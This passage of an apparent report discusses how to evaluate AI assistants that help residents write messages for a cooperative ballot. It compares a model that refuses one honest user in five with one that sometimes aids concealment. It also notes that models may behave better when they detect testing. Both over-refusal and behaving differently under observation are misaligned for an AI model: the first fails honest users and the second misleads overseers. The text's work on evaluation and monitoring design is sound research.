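Model C never helps with concealment, but it turns away one honest user in five. If 960 of 1,000 requests are honest, as in the earlier example, model C fails 192 honest users and model A fails 96. Model C also stops four more of the 40 dishonest requests than model A does. Even model A may have a hidden problem, since its 90% could be an average of 100% on single messages and 80% on longer conversations.

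The developer should keep some scenarios out of training, since practice on close copies can inflate the score. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, an effect Zaman and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure. To resemble messages from real residents, the test requests should include typing mistakes and complaints about the chair, and some should leave out the quorum.

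### What happens after the conversation

A model could pass every version of this test and still contribute to a dishonest campaign. The resident might change £60,000 to £90,000 after copying the letter, hold the letter back until the night before the vote, or collect five disguised letters from separate conversations that would each look fine to a grader.

A conversation test also can't establish whether the claims in it are true. If the resident invents a surveyor's finding and presents it as real, a careful assistant may repeat it in good faith. The grader sees only the conversation and has no surveyor's report to check the claim against.

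Researchers could learn more by running mock votes with 60 people. They could assign roles in an invented cooperative, let both sides use an assistant for a week, and compare the assistant's drafts with the messages members received. Afterwards they could ask members who they thought had written each message, and whether knowing the real author would have changed their vote. People playing a role have less to lose than real residents, so a mock vote might understate how far residents would go to win. Researchers would still see which honest drafts people most often turn into misleading ones.

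### The privacy cost of monitoring users

Developers can also study real conversations. Anthropic used a tool called Clio to learn how people used Claude around the 2024 US election. Clio condenses conversations into descriptions of common topics, so analysts can see what people discussed without reading the conversations themselves.

In October 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The 0.002% that broke Anthropic's election rules would be about five conversations in a sample that size, so the true rate could easily be half or double. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, which used different Anthropic data, also found that people wanted information rather than recommendations.

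That may be less true of small votes. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A residents' ballot gets even less coverage, so members may rely on an assistant more. But such ballots would be hard to find in the data. More than 5% of American conversations on Claude's app concerned elections or voting on Election Day, but cooperatives vote throughout the year, so a tool that reports only common topics may never list their votes.

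Outside researchers can use these tools too. Three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic limited its right to review their findings mainly to privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that could help people break its rules. It withheld descriptions covering about 3% to 4% of the conversations it reviewed because they revealed "how users got around our safeguards". That is understandable, but someone checking how residents obtain disguised letters would want those descriptions.

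A developer can't tell from aggregate counts what happened to one letter. It would have to read the resident's conversations over several weeks, link them to the supporters' accounts and perhaps obtain the messages the neighbours received. In trying to protect the neighbours, it would create another file on them, including Maureen's bereavement and Colin's arrears, though neither of them ever used the assistant.

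Monitoring conversations for violations would also mean reading many harmless ones. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 breaks the rules, and an automated classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so staff would read roughly 500 harmless conversations for each real violation. Some of these would be sensitive. For example, a union branch planning a strike ballot has good reason to keep its count of likely votes private, especially if the employer pays for the software.

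Monitoring on this scale would be out of proportion to a parking dispute. Developers can publish counts for community votes alongside those for elections, provided the counts don't identify anyone. They can reserve investigations of individual accounts for cases with specific signs of serious abuse, such as one company running disguised campaigns in hundreds of buildings. They can also ask users to donate conversations, with the neighbours' details removed. People with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer, so donated conversations would be better evidence of over-refusal than of deception.
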